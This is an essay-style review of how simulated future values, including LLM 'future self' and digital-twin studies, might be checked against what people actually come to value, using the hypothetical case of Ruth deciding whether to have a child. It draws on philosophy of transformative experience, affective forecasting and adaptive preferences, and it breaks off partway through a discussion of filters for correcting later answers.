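# Testing simulated post-experience values against what people later come to value

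## What is being tested, and against what

A person deciding whether to have a first child has to guess what she will care about once the child exists. Value extrapolation is any procedure that starts from a person's present values and works out what that person would value under other conditions. Some proposals do this by simulating the person going through the experience and recording what the simulated person values at the end. The only direct way to check such a simulation is to ask the real person what she values after she has had the experience. Her answer is not obviously the right standard for judging the simulation, partly because people use "what she would want" to mean several different things.

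Suppose Ruth, a thirty-two-year-old translator, is deciding whether to have a child. She is healthy and has savings and a willing partner, so she only has to make up her mind. She values the freedom to arrange her own days and suspects that she would resent losing it. Friends with children tell her that she will stop minding. She does not know whether to believe them, or whether their being right would be a reason to have a child.

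### Why Ruth cannot simply think it through

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this choice a central example of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In her sense, a transformative experience changes a person in two ways. It is epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches her what the experience is like, which she could not have learned without having it. It is also personally transformative, meaning that it alters a core preference or her understanding of who she is. A first taste of Vegemite is probably transformative only in the first way. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, describes how the epistemic change leads to the personal one. Once a person knows what the experience is like, she can imagine situations that she could not imagine before. She learns from imagining them, and what she cares about shifts in response.

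On Paul's account, a description cannot tell Ruth what the new life would be like, any more than it could convey the color of the sky to someone who has never seen color. Statistics cannot tell her either, since she might know how likely she is to have a certain amount of joy and a certain amount of stress and still not know what living that life would be like. If she wants to choose by comparing what the two lives would be like, she is missing one side of the comparison. The preferences she would use to compare them may also change along the way. Paul suggests that Ruth instead ask whether she wants the discovery itself. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, calls this answer surprising, since the value of discovery has to hold whether the experience turns out good or bad.

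Many philosophers think Ruth knows more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their objections. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have helped to raise a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Amy Kind treats the problem as one of limited imagination, so that a sufficiently imaginative person could extrapolate from an evening's babysitting to parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that someone with sufficiently similar experience may already have gone through the transformation, in which case parenthood is not transformative for her. The reply is consistent, but it means that whether parenthood is transformative depends on the person, and Ruth may be unable to tell beforehand whether it would be for her.

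A different objection matters more for simulation. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that the novelty of the experience adds nothing to Paul's argument. In their example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe, and it is rational to look. Paul answers that a person who looks for that reason is relying on other people's valuations, not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. That may be a fair complaint about authentic choice, but it doesn't refute the point that knowing what an experience is like is different from knowing how one will regard it afterwards. A simulation could supply the second kind of knowledge without the first.

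### From the problem to the proposal

Simulation is an attempt to predict what Ruth in particular would value as a parent, rather than what parents in general value. Richard Pettigrew proposes using group statistics instead. He would gather evidence on how people's preferences change after an experience, then weight each preference Ruth might end up with by its likelihood. Sarah Moss's work on probabilistic knowledge shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Ruth cannot take the one-in-two figure as her own until she knows which group she belongs to, and with parenthood she may not know which of her traits matter.

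The more ambitious versions are thought experiments. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI that would use a readout of a person's brain, or an approximate model of her mind, and take into account what she will predictably regret. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a ghostly copy of Carlsmith that can see how different timelines would unfold. In a more elaborate variant, the ghost founds a civilization before reporting back on what it values.

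Cruder versions already exist. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who each had a real decision pending. Most of them talked for at least seven minutes with a simulated self thirty years older who had taken one of the options. This future self had memories written by a language model, an aged image of the participant's face and a clone of their voice. Among participants who met a future self for each of their two options, 34.2% changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of a control group who only thought the decision over. The researchers designed the memories to show each path turning out well, and they warn users against treating them as prophecies. Some participants still revised consequential decisions after talking with a future self whose accuracy nobody had checked.

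If Paul is right that description cannot convey the experience of parenthood, there is reason to be wary of a language model's predictions about Ruth. The model learns about parenthood largely from what parents have written, which is the same kind of material that Ruth's friends have been offering her. Such material might still be enough to predict her values, but that has to be tested.

### Five things that can come apart

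One example of a questionnaire item is "How important is it to you to make your own decisions about your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 6. At least five answers might count as Ruth's. The scores below are invented.

| | How to obtain it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | Ask Ruth today | 5 |
| Her own forecast | Ask Ruth today what she will answer when the child is five | 4 |
| Simulated later values | Take a model of Ruth through the birth and the five years, then ask the model | 2 |
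| Actual later values | Ask Ruth when the child is five | 3 |
| Idealized values | Work out what she would answer with full information, relevant experience and careful reflection | 6 |

No two of these agree, and the gaps mean different things. The drop from 5 to 3 is a change in Ruth. She forecast a 4, which was one point too high, and the simulation gave a 2, which was one point too low. On the day she decides, she can see that the forecast and the simulation disagree by two points, but she doesn't yet have the later answer that would show how far off each one is.

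The idealized score can be understood through a family of theories that Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review of an article by Connie Rosati. On these theories, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, the lives open to her. Suppose that Ruth, rested and fully acquainted with both lives, would conclude that her independence mattered even more than she thinks today, and that five years of broken nights and other people's expectations had worn down her sense of it. The simulation would then be a decent predictor of her later questionnaire answer but a terrible guide to her idealized values. A simulation with an output of 6 would predict her later answer poorly and her idealized values well. Her present answer would be closer to the ideal than either of the later ones.

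Researchers can also test a simulation against the wrong row of the table without noticing. A digital twin is a model built from one real person's answers to many questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work in which digital twins reproduced participants' answers to a withheld social survey 86% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. That is evidence about present values, and a twin that matched every answer Ruth would give this week could still be badly wrong about her answers in the week her child turns five.

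### Feelings, values and being glad

"What Ruth values later" can refer to several measurements. Her feelings are what she experiences from hour to hour. Life satisfaction is her overall judgment of how her life is going. Basic values are her broad priorities, such as security or independence. A preference between options is narrower. For example, she might now choose a four-day week over a promotion. Later endorsement is whether she is glad she had the child.

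These can change independently. Ruth at thirty-eight may be tired and short-tempered most evenings, rate her life highly, hold much the same basic values as before, want the four-day week, and find it unthinkable to wish she had never had the child. The novelist Zadie Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly distinguishes joy from pleasure, writing that her child is mostly a joy but gives not much pleasure at all. A forecast of how much pleasure she would get from parenthood could be wrong even if a forecast of whether she would endorse having the child was right.

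Endorsement is the measure most likely to mislead, because the choice itself can produce it. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) says that being glad, in the relevant sense, is more than an emotion and means preferring that things turned out this way. He discusses Harman's case of a hearing mother deciding whether to give her deaf baby cochlear implants. If she forgoes them, he will probably grow up to value Deaf culture, and she will be glad of her decision. If she goes ahead, she will probably be glad of that too. Both predictions may be correct, but neither settles what she should do. Howard also gives a harsher example, an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically.

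Like the mother, Ruth might be equally glad of her choice whether she became a parent or stayed as she was. A simulation that predicted this would pass any check on the path she took but wouldn't help her choose. Howard's remedy is to compare the attitudes that would arise in all the relevant futures. But Ruth will live only one of them, so her actual later values can confirm at most half of that comparison.

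Studies of simulators vary just as much in what they measure. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) took simulated people through eleven life events, including retirement and a career change, and gave them a 44-item personality questionnaire before and after. Personality traits such as neuroticism describe how a person tends to feel and act, so a simulator could get the direction of change in these traits right and still get the person's priorities wrong. The future selves that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built talked about achievements, daily feelings and meaning. On average, participants rated the accounts of achievement 5.85, those of meaning 5.70 and those of feeling 5.01. These ratings suggest that how life will feel is not the main thing people want to hear about from a later self.

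### Schwartz's circle of values

The leading theory of basic values is Shalom Schwartz's. It defines ten values by the motivation behind each: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, illustrates this with an employee whose superior asks her to do something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security, which are neighbors on the circle, but violates self-direction, which lies opposite. Refusing does the reverse. A person can prize both freedom and obedience without logical contradiction, but she will keep running into situations where she cannot act on both.

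The questionnaire item about making one's own decisions belongs to self-direction. If having a child makes security matter more to Ruth, the theory suggests that conformity should also matter slightly more to her and self-direction slightly less. Bardi and colleagues found this kind of pattern across four longitudinal studies, with compatible values changing in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. This gives a rough plausibility check on a simulation, since a large rise in both security and self-direction would need explaining. The check is weak, though, because a simulator could reproduce this pattern and still get the direction of Ruth's changes wrong.

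Averages can hide the same failure. A whole group may come to value security more while everyone keeps the same rank, or the average may stay the same while individuals change rank. A simulator that had learned only the typical effect of parenthood could correctly predict the average change among parents but still be wrong about how Ruth's values would change.

### Three views of the test

Suppose Ruth has the child, and five years later her answers differ from the simulation's. On one view, the simulation was wrong, because it was supposed to predict what she actually came to value. On another view, her answers count against the simulation, but only after correction for anything that may have distorted them, such as exhaustion, a faulty memory or a new understanding of the question. On the remaining view, the standard is idealized values, so the simulation may be right and Ruth may currently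 be mistaken.

People who hold these views disagree about whether Ruth can be wrong about her own values after the experience, and about which changes in her come from learning and which from being worn down. They also disagree about whether a simulator's good record on lives people actually lead is any reason to trust it about conditions no real person ever reaches.

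## The view that real later values are the test

When a simulation outputs a 2 for how much Ruth will value her independence five years after the birth, that number is a prediction. People who hold the first of the three views would judge it as they judge any other prediction.

Proponents of this view treat the simulation's output as a claim about what a particular person would value after an experience, at a stated time and on a stated measure. Researchers can ask the same questions of people who later have the experience. If their answers differ from the output, proponents conclude that the output was wrong.

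Much of the argument's appeal is that a simulation could pass the other checks and still be wrong about Ruth. On the day she decides, she can ask whether the simulated parent sounds like her, whether its answers agree with what her friends say, and whether its changes fit Schwartz's circle. The outcome test also doesn't require anyone to settle what is good for Ruth, which philosophers are unlikely to agree on. Anyone who dismisses her later answer by claiming she is mistaken about her own values needs independent evidence of the mistake, because otherwise no answer she gave could count against the simulation.

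The test covers only the life Ruth goes on to live, and a forecast that passes does not settle what she should do. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) discuss a standard for law and policy on which an intervention is good if it makes people better off by their own judgment. They argue that this standard gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. This is a problem for choosing between two lives, but each forecast is still true or false of the life it describes.

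### Experienced utility

Economists and psychologists have long reasoned this way about feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. An observer couldn't tell from his choices that one toaster hurts him, and would have to measure his pain as it happens.

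Once researchers measure experience separately, they can test whether people predict it correctly. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which participants could not predict how a week of repeated exposure to ice cream, low-fat yogurt and music would change how much they liked them. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored basing economic appraisal on measured experience, partly because people make systematic errors when they forecast it.

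Research on affective forecasts uses the same criterion. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe students who overestimated how happy or unhappy a dormitory assignment would make them, and professors who overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure. Psychologists call this overestimation the impact bias. The forecasts count as errors because people later reported feeling something different. The method cannot test whether the professors should have felt worse than they said they did.

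Values are not feelings, however, and Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where someone has already made a separate value judgment that experience is the relevant criterion. A patient who wants to know how much a procedure will hurt has made that judgment, but Ruth hasn't if she wants to know what she will care about. The outcome argument about values therefore relies on the same procedure of predicting, waiting and comparing, but not on the assumption that pleasure is what matters.

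Even for feelings, someone has to specify which later report is the outcome. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish instant utility, which a person reports moment by moment, from remembered utility, which is her verdict on the whole episode afterwards. They also define a total utility for the episode. They assume that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. Together with a technical continuity condition, these assumptions imply that total utility ranks episodes by

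U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v rescales the ratings so that they can be added up, with neutral moments counting as zero. A minute of pain counts the same whenever it comes.

How people remember an experience can depend very little on how long it lasted. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. Their ratings tracked the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and at the end (a correlation of 0.67) and were almost unrelated to the procedure's length (0.03). In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients rated the procedure better overall.

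Suppose, for example, that a procedure has nine minutes of pain at level 4 and a last minute at level 8. The total is 44, and the average of the peak and the end is 8. Adding a minute at level 2 raises the total to 46 but lowers the peak-end average to 5. A simulator of total pain and a simulator of remembered pain should give different answers about whether the extra minute made things worse, and both could be right. Similarly, testing a prediction of Ruth's hour-to-hour feelings requires hour-to-hour reports, not her answers to a values questionnaire.

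### Imagining an event or asking someone who has been through it

If later reports are the standard, methods can be compared by how well they predict those reports. In experiments published in *Science* in 2009, Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson compared imagining an event from a description with surrogation, which means using the report of someone who has already had the experience.

In the first experiment, 33 undergraduate women each had a five-minute "speed date" with one of eight men. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), some women first saw the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his height, hometown and favorite movie. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with the same man. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment, went on the date and then rated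 it. The predictions of women who had seen the rating were off by 49% less than those of women who had seen the profile.

In National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, Gilbert rejects the explanation that the men had flattered themselves in their profiles, because exaggerated profiles would have led the women to expect too much, and they enjoyed the dates more than they had predicted. Despite their results, three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have given them the better forecast for the date they had just been on, and 84% would have preferred a profile for a future date.

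The second experiment used an unpleasant event. The researchers told 88 students that someone would read a story they had written and assign them one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of all three types. The others learned only how one student, from a separate group of 25, had felt after being assigned the negative type. All 88 then received the negative type, which described people who sacrifice their beliefs because they want contentment. Students who saw the other student's report made 63% less error in forecasting their own feelings than those who read the descriptions. When the researchers described the experiment to another 63 students, most still expected the descriptions to be more useful.

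These percentages are relative, so a 49% reduction could mean missing by about 10 points instead of 20, or by about 20 instead of 40. In the first experiment, the stranger's rating may also have partly produced the outcome it seemed to predict. After making their forecasts, all the women saw whichever information they had lacked, so everyone knew the rating before the date. A woman who had just read that someone else gave the man an 80 may have enjoyed his company more because of it.

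Still, the result is plausible, and an earlier study by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, described in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009), suggests why. Participants received a prize and then did a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, arguably because they pictured the prize and forgot about the task. Those who had only another participant's report predicted accurately, because that person's rating already reflected the tedium. A mother's account of her fifth year may likewise reflect things Ruth would never think to imagine.

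That counts in favor of real reports over imagined futures, but it is weaker evidence about elaborate simulations. Details like a photograph and a favorite food gave the students little to go on, while a simulator might have hours of interviews with Ruth. The events were also short and mild. A five-minute date or an unflattering label is unlikely to change anyone's priorities, and the students were predicting their feelings, not their values. Still, the experiments suggest a benchmark. A simulator of Ruth as a parent should at least predict her later answers better than one existing parent's report does.

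People might give such reports less weight when they also have other information. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people with no close experience of kidney disease to predict how happy they would be after living with it for a year. Some read a description of the disease and its dialysis treatment, some read only that ten patients reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9, and some read both. Predictions were closest to 6.5 among people who read only the average, furthest from it among those who read only the description, and in between among those who read both. Even the people who read only the average predicted that they would be less happy than the patients were.

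Walsh and Ayton treat those lower predictions as errors. But they did not observe any respondent developing kidney disease, so they measured accuracy by how close the predictions were to the patients' average. That is a reasonable substitute when the event is rare, but on the outcome view it does not test any individual forecast, because a respondent who predicted a 5 might have been right about herself.

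### Can other people's reports tell Ruth anything?

Paul would object earlier in the argument to relying on reports. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) starts from the standard theory of rational choice, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and recommends the act with the highest total. If Ruth chooses by what parenthood would be like for her, she cannot assign it a value. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. Maximin, for example, recommends the act whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires values but not probabilities. In Paul's view, other parents' testimony cannot supply those values either, because it is only more description.

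Paul says that even if a perfect duplicate of Ruth had a child and told Ruth about it, that probably wouldn't be enough for Ruth to know what having a child is like. A perfect duplicate is about the best simulation anyone could hope for. Paul allows that a person might assign parenthood a value close to the real one, but regards this as luck, so the assignment was still not rationally acceptable.

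A record of outcomes would make a difference here. If duplicates had reported on a thousand earlier parents and been right about nearly all of them, Ruth would still not know what parenthood is like, but she would have evidence for relying on her own duplicate's answer about what she would value. If she relied on that answer and it turned out to be right, it would be odd to call her success a lucky guess.

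*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) defends the general point behind this. Paul's argument assumes that someone who cannot know what an experience would be like cannot know its value either. Harman denies this with two examples. One is a mystery box much like the one in *Expecting the Unexpected*, and the other is a box that leaves everyone who opens it lastingly less happy. An onlooker can know that the first is worth opening and the second is not, with no idea what is inside either.

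A parallel from ordinary life is Cecile, an imagined woman who cannot picture the devotion or sleeplessness of parenthood at all. Friends with children, and older friends without them, can tell her what they find valuable in their lives. A trusted adviser might add that most people of her personality type, in her situation, have richer lives as parents. Harman thinks this testimony could give Cecile knowledge and a good basis for a rational decision. Her choice would still be rational if things went badly, because rationality depends on the evidence she had.

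Paul replies that the chooser in the mystery box case is relying on other people's valuations, and the same reply applies to Cecile. Harman answers that Paul's conclusion is then much less interesting than it seemed, because Cecile can still decide rationally by talking to people. For testing simulations, Harman's position is stronger, because a forecast of values needs to be accurate and Paul's argument doesn't show that accuracy requires acquaintance with the experience.

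Paul also has a more ordinary reason for doubting parents' testimony. In UNC's *What It's Like to be a Parent*, Paul notes that studies show little evidence that parents are more satisfied with their lives than adults without children. Harman responds that everyday happiness is not the main thing that makes parenthood valuable. Both could be right, because life satisfaction and the worth of being a parent are different things to measure. Harman does accept that some testimony should be discounted, particularly when a parent infers that her life is better merely from being glad that her child exists.

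### From the average parent to Ruth

Harman thinks Ruth can know what a given kind of parenthood would be like, but grants that she might not know which kind she will get. The baby may sleep badly, for example, or the mother may develop postpartum depression. Cecile's adviser speaks of the vast majority of people like Cecile, which leaves a minority for whom the advice is wrong.

How much this matters depends on how much people differ. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports Gilbert's guess that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. Gilbert accepts that surrogation works poorly where responses vary widely, but considers such cases rare. People may respond alike to warmth or winning, but it is less obvious that new parents are alike in how much they end up minding the loss of their free evenings. In the speed-date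 study, the woman whose rating helped had met the same man, whereas Ruth's friends are raising different children with different partners. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience" (2025)*, a statistics blog post that defends generalizing from others, points out that parents deciding on a second child are directly informed by the first, but Ruth has no such experience to draw on.

To improve on the group average, a simulator would have to predict individuals' later values more accurately. In an example with invented numbers, a hundred women all rate their independence at 5 before having a child. Five years later, half still answer 5 and half answer 3. Predicting the average, 4, for every woman is right for the group but misses each woman's answer by one point. A simulator that predicts either 3 or 5 for each woman, and picks correctly 70% of the time, misses by 0.6 points on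 average, so it does better than the group average on that measure.

But when the simulator is wrong, it is off by two points. Under the common practice of squaring the errors, which gives large misses more weight, it does worse than the average, scoring 1.2 against 1. It would have to pick correctly more than 75% of the time to do better. Whoever runs the test therefore has to decide beforehand how heavily to count large misses.

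The third step of the outcome argument also needs amending for forecasts that come with probabilities. If a simulator gives Ruth a 70% chance of answering 3 and she answers 5, the forecast may still have been good. To find out, researchers would have to check whether, among many people who had received similar forecasts, about 70% gave the predicted answer.

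## The view that later values count only after correction

Five years after the birth, Ruth rates the importance of making her own decisions at 3, one point above the simulation's 2. But suppose she answered after three nights of almost no sleep, and she answers 4 when asked again after a restful month. If the rested answer is better evidence, the simulation was off by two points.

People who want to correct later answers before using them accept much of the outcome argument, including that what Ruth says as a parent is evidence about what matters to her. But they think some answers come about in ways that make them poor evidence, and that whether a simulation matches those answers should not count for or against it. It is hard to identify such answers without simply throwing out the ones somebody dislikes. Philosophers have mostly worked on this problem in connection with later endorsement.

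### Reflection for Desires

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) starts with a choice between working on a philosophy paper and going to a movie. Harman realizes that she will be glad the next day if she works on the paper, and concludes that she should work on it. People reason like this all the time, and nothing seems wrong with it.

The same reasoning gives a stranger result for the deaf baby, whom Harman calls Stevie. If his parents refuse the implant, they will love the deaf adult he becomes and be glad they refused, so apparently they should refuse. A fourteen-year-old could likewise reason that she should conceive a child now because she would love him and be glad she had him. Harman takes it as uncontroversial that she should wait.

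Some bad instances are easy to explain. A drug might lead someone to make ruinous choices and feel happy with them, but that gladness would be unreasonable. An explorer might come home glad about an important discovery that misleading evidence has led him to believe he made. But Stevie's parents and the young mother need not be confused about anything. Harman therefore looks for a principle that would make their reasoning work, and calls it Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Strictly, it applies only to someone who has already settled on an option, since otherwise she cannot predict her later preference.

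The principle is appealing because it resembles one about belief. If Ruth knows that next week, with more evidence and a clear head, she will believe an apartment is damp, she has reason to believe it today, because her later self is in effect an expert. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and whether the apartment is damp does not depend on when she considers it. Desires would work the same way if a reasonable person always preferred whatever was best.

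Harman denies that reasonable people always do. The woman who had a child at fourteen may grant that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still doesn't wish that her actual child had never existed, and Harman finds this preference reasonable. She is not mistaken about how the two lives compare, so love has not warped her judgment. She prefers the life with this child in it. Before she conceived, there was no such child for her to love, so the same preference would not have been reasonable. What she can reasonably want has changed without any improvement in her information or judgment, so Reflection for Desires is false.

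Love may not be the only thing with this effect. Harman borrows Derek Parfit's case of a patient who faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she should prefer the Sunday operation. If she wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether she has had the operation, she will hope that she had the more painful one the day before, because then it is over. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable.

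The argument also limits what Ruth can learn from other people's gladness. Some deaf adults argue that parents should not cure deafness in babies, because they are themselves glad, and reasonably so, that nobody cured theirs. Harman replies that their gladness is reasonable because deafness has already shaped who they are, which is not yet true of a baby. Likewise, when a friend tells Ruth that she would not give up her daughter for anything, the friend is expressing a preference that Ruth has no grounds to share yet.

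### Glad either way

The fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to argue for waiting. If she waits, in her twenties she will have a different child, whom Harman names Tommy, and she will be glad she waited because otherwise Tommy would not exist. The argument therefore supports both conceiving at fourteen and waiting, so her later endorsement cannot settle the choice.

Harman also rejects the conclusion that she can't go wrong, because her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, however glad of it she would be. Comparing how glad each choice would make her doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and a career and can barely cover her expenses. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If Mary stops at four, she will be glad in a mild, sensible way. If she has the fifth, she will find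 the thought of that child not existing unbearable. She would be more strongly glad of the worse choice, because people feel more strongly about someone they love than about having been prudent.

Ruth's position is similar, except that nobody knows which of her options is better. If a simulator rated her gladness at 9 out of 10 as a mother and 7 without children, the difference might show only that people love their children more than they love having free evenings.

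Endorsement is also too easy to predict. If 95 of every 100 mothers say they are glad they had their children (an invented figure), a program that predicts gladness for every mother will be right 95% of the time without using any information about individual mothers.

Harman objects to using later gladness to infer what Ruth should do now. Whether her answer needs correcting therefore depends on whether researchers are using it to score a forecast or to advise somebody.

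In ordinary cases, Harman still regards later gladness as a good sign. Working on the paper, for example, will make things go better, which explains both why she will be glad she did it and why she should do it. She gives a partial list of conditions that undermine the sign: the gladness is unreasonable, results from misleading evidence, arises from love for someone, or arises from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

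### Looking at the other future

A circus clown from the Fratellini family blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a boy. Howard imagines the father thinking that clowning is the best profession in the world, that a proper clown has to walk comically, and that his son would one day be glad. The son did become glad, but breaking his legs was still wrong.

Howard does not conclude that such predictions are useless to parents. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a wager that children will eventually recognize its wisdom, and parents make that wager when they insist on piano lessons. John Rawls was more suspicious, and gave the example of a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient both abandon a philosophical belief and approve of the treatment. If the treatment simply implants the approval, the approval cannot justify the treatment. Howard answers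 that all values have causes, and that the patient may now have reasons of her own for approving. If Howard is right, we cannot discount Ruth's new values just because parenthood caused them.

Howard argues that the father's mistake was to consider only one future. Howard recommends comparing futures and also checking whether the person's attitude in each would be reasonable. An act has support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret its omission. How glad the person would be does not matter, because each option might give a child different values by which to judge it.

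| Decision | Attitude if done | Attitude if not done | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the paper | Glad | Regretful | Work on it |
| Break the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only as a way of coping | Glad, and reasonably so | Leave his legs alone |
| Refuse the implant | Glad, and reasonably so | Glad, and reasonably so | Nothing yet |

Ruth's decision probably resembles the one about the implant. Howard says that when the comparison is inconclusive, the options may still differ in value, and the person has to keep deliberating on other grounds.

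Harman holds that the experiences deafness makes possible do not outweigh what it takes away, so the deaf baby's parents should choose the implant. Howard doubts that anyone has shown this, and thinks a mother who refused the implant might be making the right decision for a bad reason. The case against Reflection for Desires does not depend on who is right. Harman needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer refusing the implant, and the case of the fourteen-year-old provides a separate counterexample.

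Harman trusts later gladness unless something undermines it, while Howard distrusts it until something else supports it. Even after a minor choice, such as whether to work on a paper or catch up with an old friend, a person can be glad whichever she chose. Howard also thinks Harman's list of what undermines gladness excludes too much. Piano lessons, for example, may shape a child's character. The adult's gladness about them may then come partly from who she has become, and a parent could no longer appeal to it.

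### Sour grapes

Howard distrusts the clown's gladness because the clown's injury left him with fewer other lives to want. The idea comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stops wanting them because he is convinced he cannot have them, and Elster calls preferences that form in this way adaptive preferences. A utilitarian who cares only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. Elster points out that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose a policy.

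As Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the fox's tastes in Elster's account change without his awareness, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, contrasts this with a fox who deliberately learns to like a sweeter fruit on a lower branch. That fox's preference would not be adaptive in Elster's sense.

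Ruth's 3 may be a case of sour grapes. Parenthood has left her few free evenings, and she now says she cares less about arranging her own days. She may have found something she values more, or she may have stopped minding the loss. If Ruth never becomes a parent and says at fifty that she never wanted to, she may likewise have adapted to not having a child.

Elster's test judges a preference by how it formed. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that many healthy preferences form in the way the test rejects. Most children who dream of being the world's best opera singer grow up to want something else without deciding to, and nobody distrusts the adult's choice of career. Nussbaum therefore defines an adaptive preference by its content, as a preference for something one should not prefer. This definition doesn't discredit the adult's choice, but it requires a list of what people should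 prefer. Begon warns of a vicious circle in which theorists draw up the list by consulting people with reliable preferences, then count preferences as reliable only if they agree with the list.

### Barnes's reply

The charge of adaptation has most damaged the credibility of disabled people's testimony. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes challenged it in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and later in a book, *The Minority Body*. Barnes's *Precis of The Minority Body* gives the book's central claim that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse, though it can do either in combination with other things. Much of the evidence comes from disabled people who say they value being disabled, and critics dismiss their reports as adaptive.

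Campbell and Stramondo's review of *The Minority Body* sets out three replies. Barnes points out that men cannot become pregnant or give birth, yet nobody treats a man's contentment with being male as an adaptation to his limited options. The charge also presupposes that disability is bad, which is what the two sides dispute. And dismissing the testimony is often what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which is believing a speaker less because of prejudice against her group. Elster's test does not presuppose that disability is bad, but according to Begon's 2018 review of the book, Barnes sets it aside because few of anyone's preferences would pass it.

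Harman agrees with Barnes that deaf adults who are glad to be deaf are not misguided. But she denies that their gladness shows that deafness is as good as hearing, because people can reasonably prefer the traits that made them who they are even when other traits would have been better for them.

Campbell and Stramondo also trust much of this testimony, but they worry that one of Barnes's replies applies equally to its defenders. If critics may not assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, perhaps defenders may not assume that they aren't. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, adds that experience supports some claims better than others. A woman deaf from birth knows whether she values her life, but she knows much less about how happy she would have been as a hearing person, just as a hearing man knows little about how happy he would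 have been as a deaf person.

Marsh also notes that disabled people disagree among themselves. Ellen Painter Dollar, a writer whose bones break easily, says she hates her disability but not her life. Reports like hers are slight evidence against the idea that people come to approve of whatever they cannot escape.

Marsh's own defense of disabled people's testimony matters more for testing simulations. If ordinary psychological processes lead disabled people to overrate their lives, the same processes affect everyone else, so questioning only one group's testimony would be inconsistent. By the same reasoning, Ruth's present 5 deserves as much suspicion as her later 3. She may prize arranging her own days partly because that is what has been available to her for ten years.

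Never diagnosing adaptation would also cause problems. Begon discusses figures from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, that the economist Amartya Sen used. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", against 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness. An official who allocated health care by these answers would favor the men. The widows' answers could accurately reflect what they wanted without showing what they were owed. Begon argues that favoring the men would be unjust even if the widows' contentment was rational, for example because they cared more about feeding their children than about feeding themselves.

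### Four filters

These arguments suggest filtering Ruth's later answers for misinformation, impaired judgment, attachment to particular people, and adaptation to narrowed options. Researchers can use a filter in testing a simulator only if they can apply it without first deciding which values are correct, because if they already knew that, they would not need Ruth's answers.

Misinformation is the easiest problem to handle. Researchers can discount an answer that rests on a factual error and changes once they correct it. Suppose Ruth has stopped caring about independence because she believes no agency would hire a translator with a small child. Researchers can show her that several would and then ask her again, without taking any view on how much independence matters. They can do less about errors concerning the life she did not lead, because nobody can check a belief such as that she would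 have been lonely without a child.

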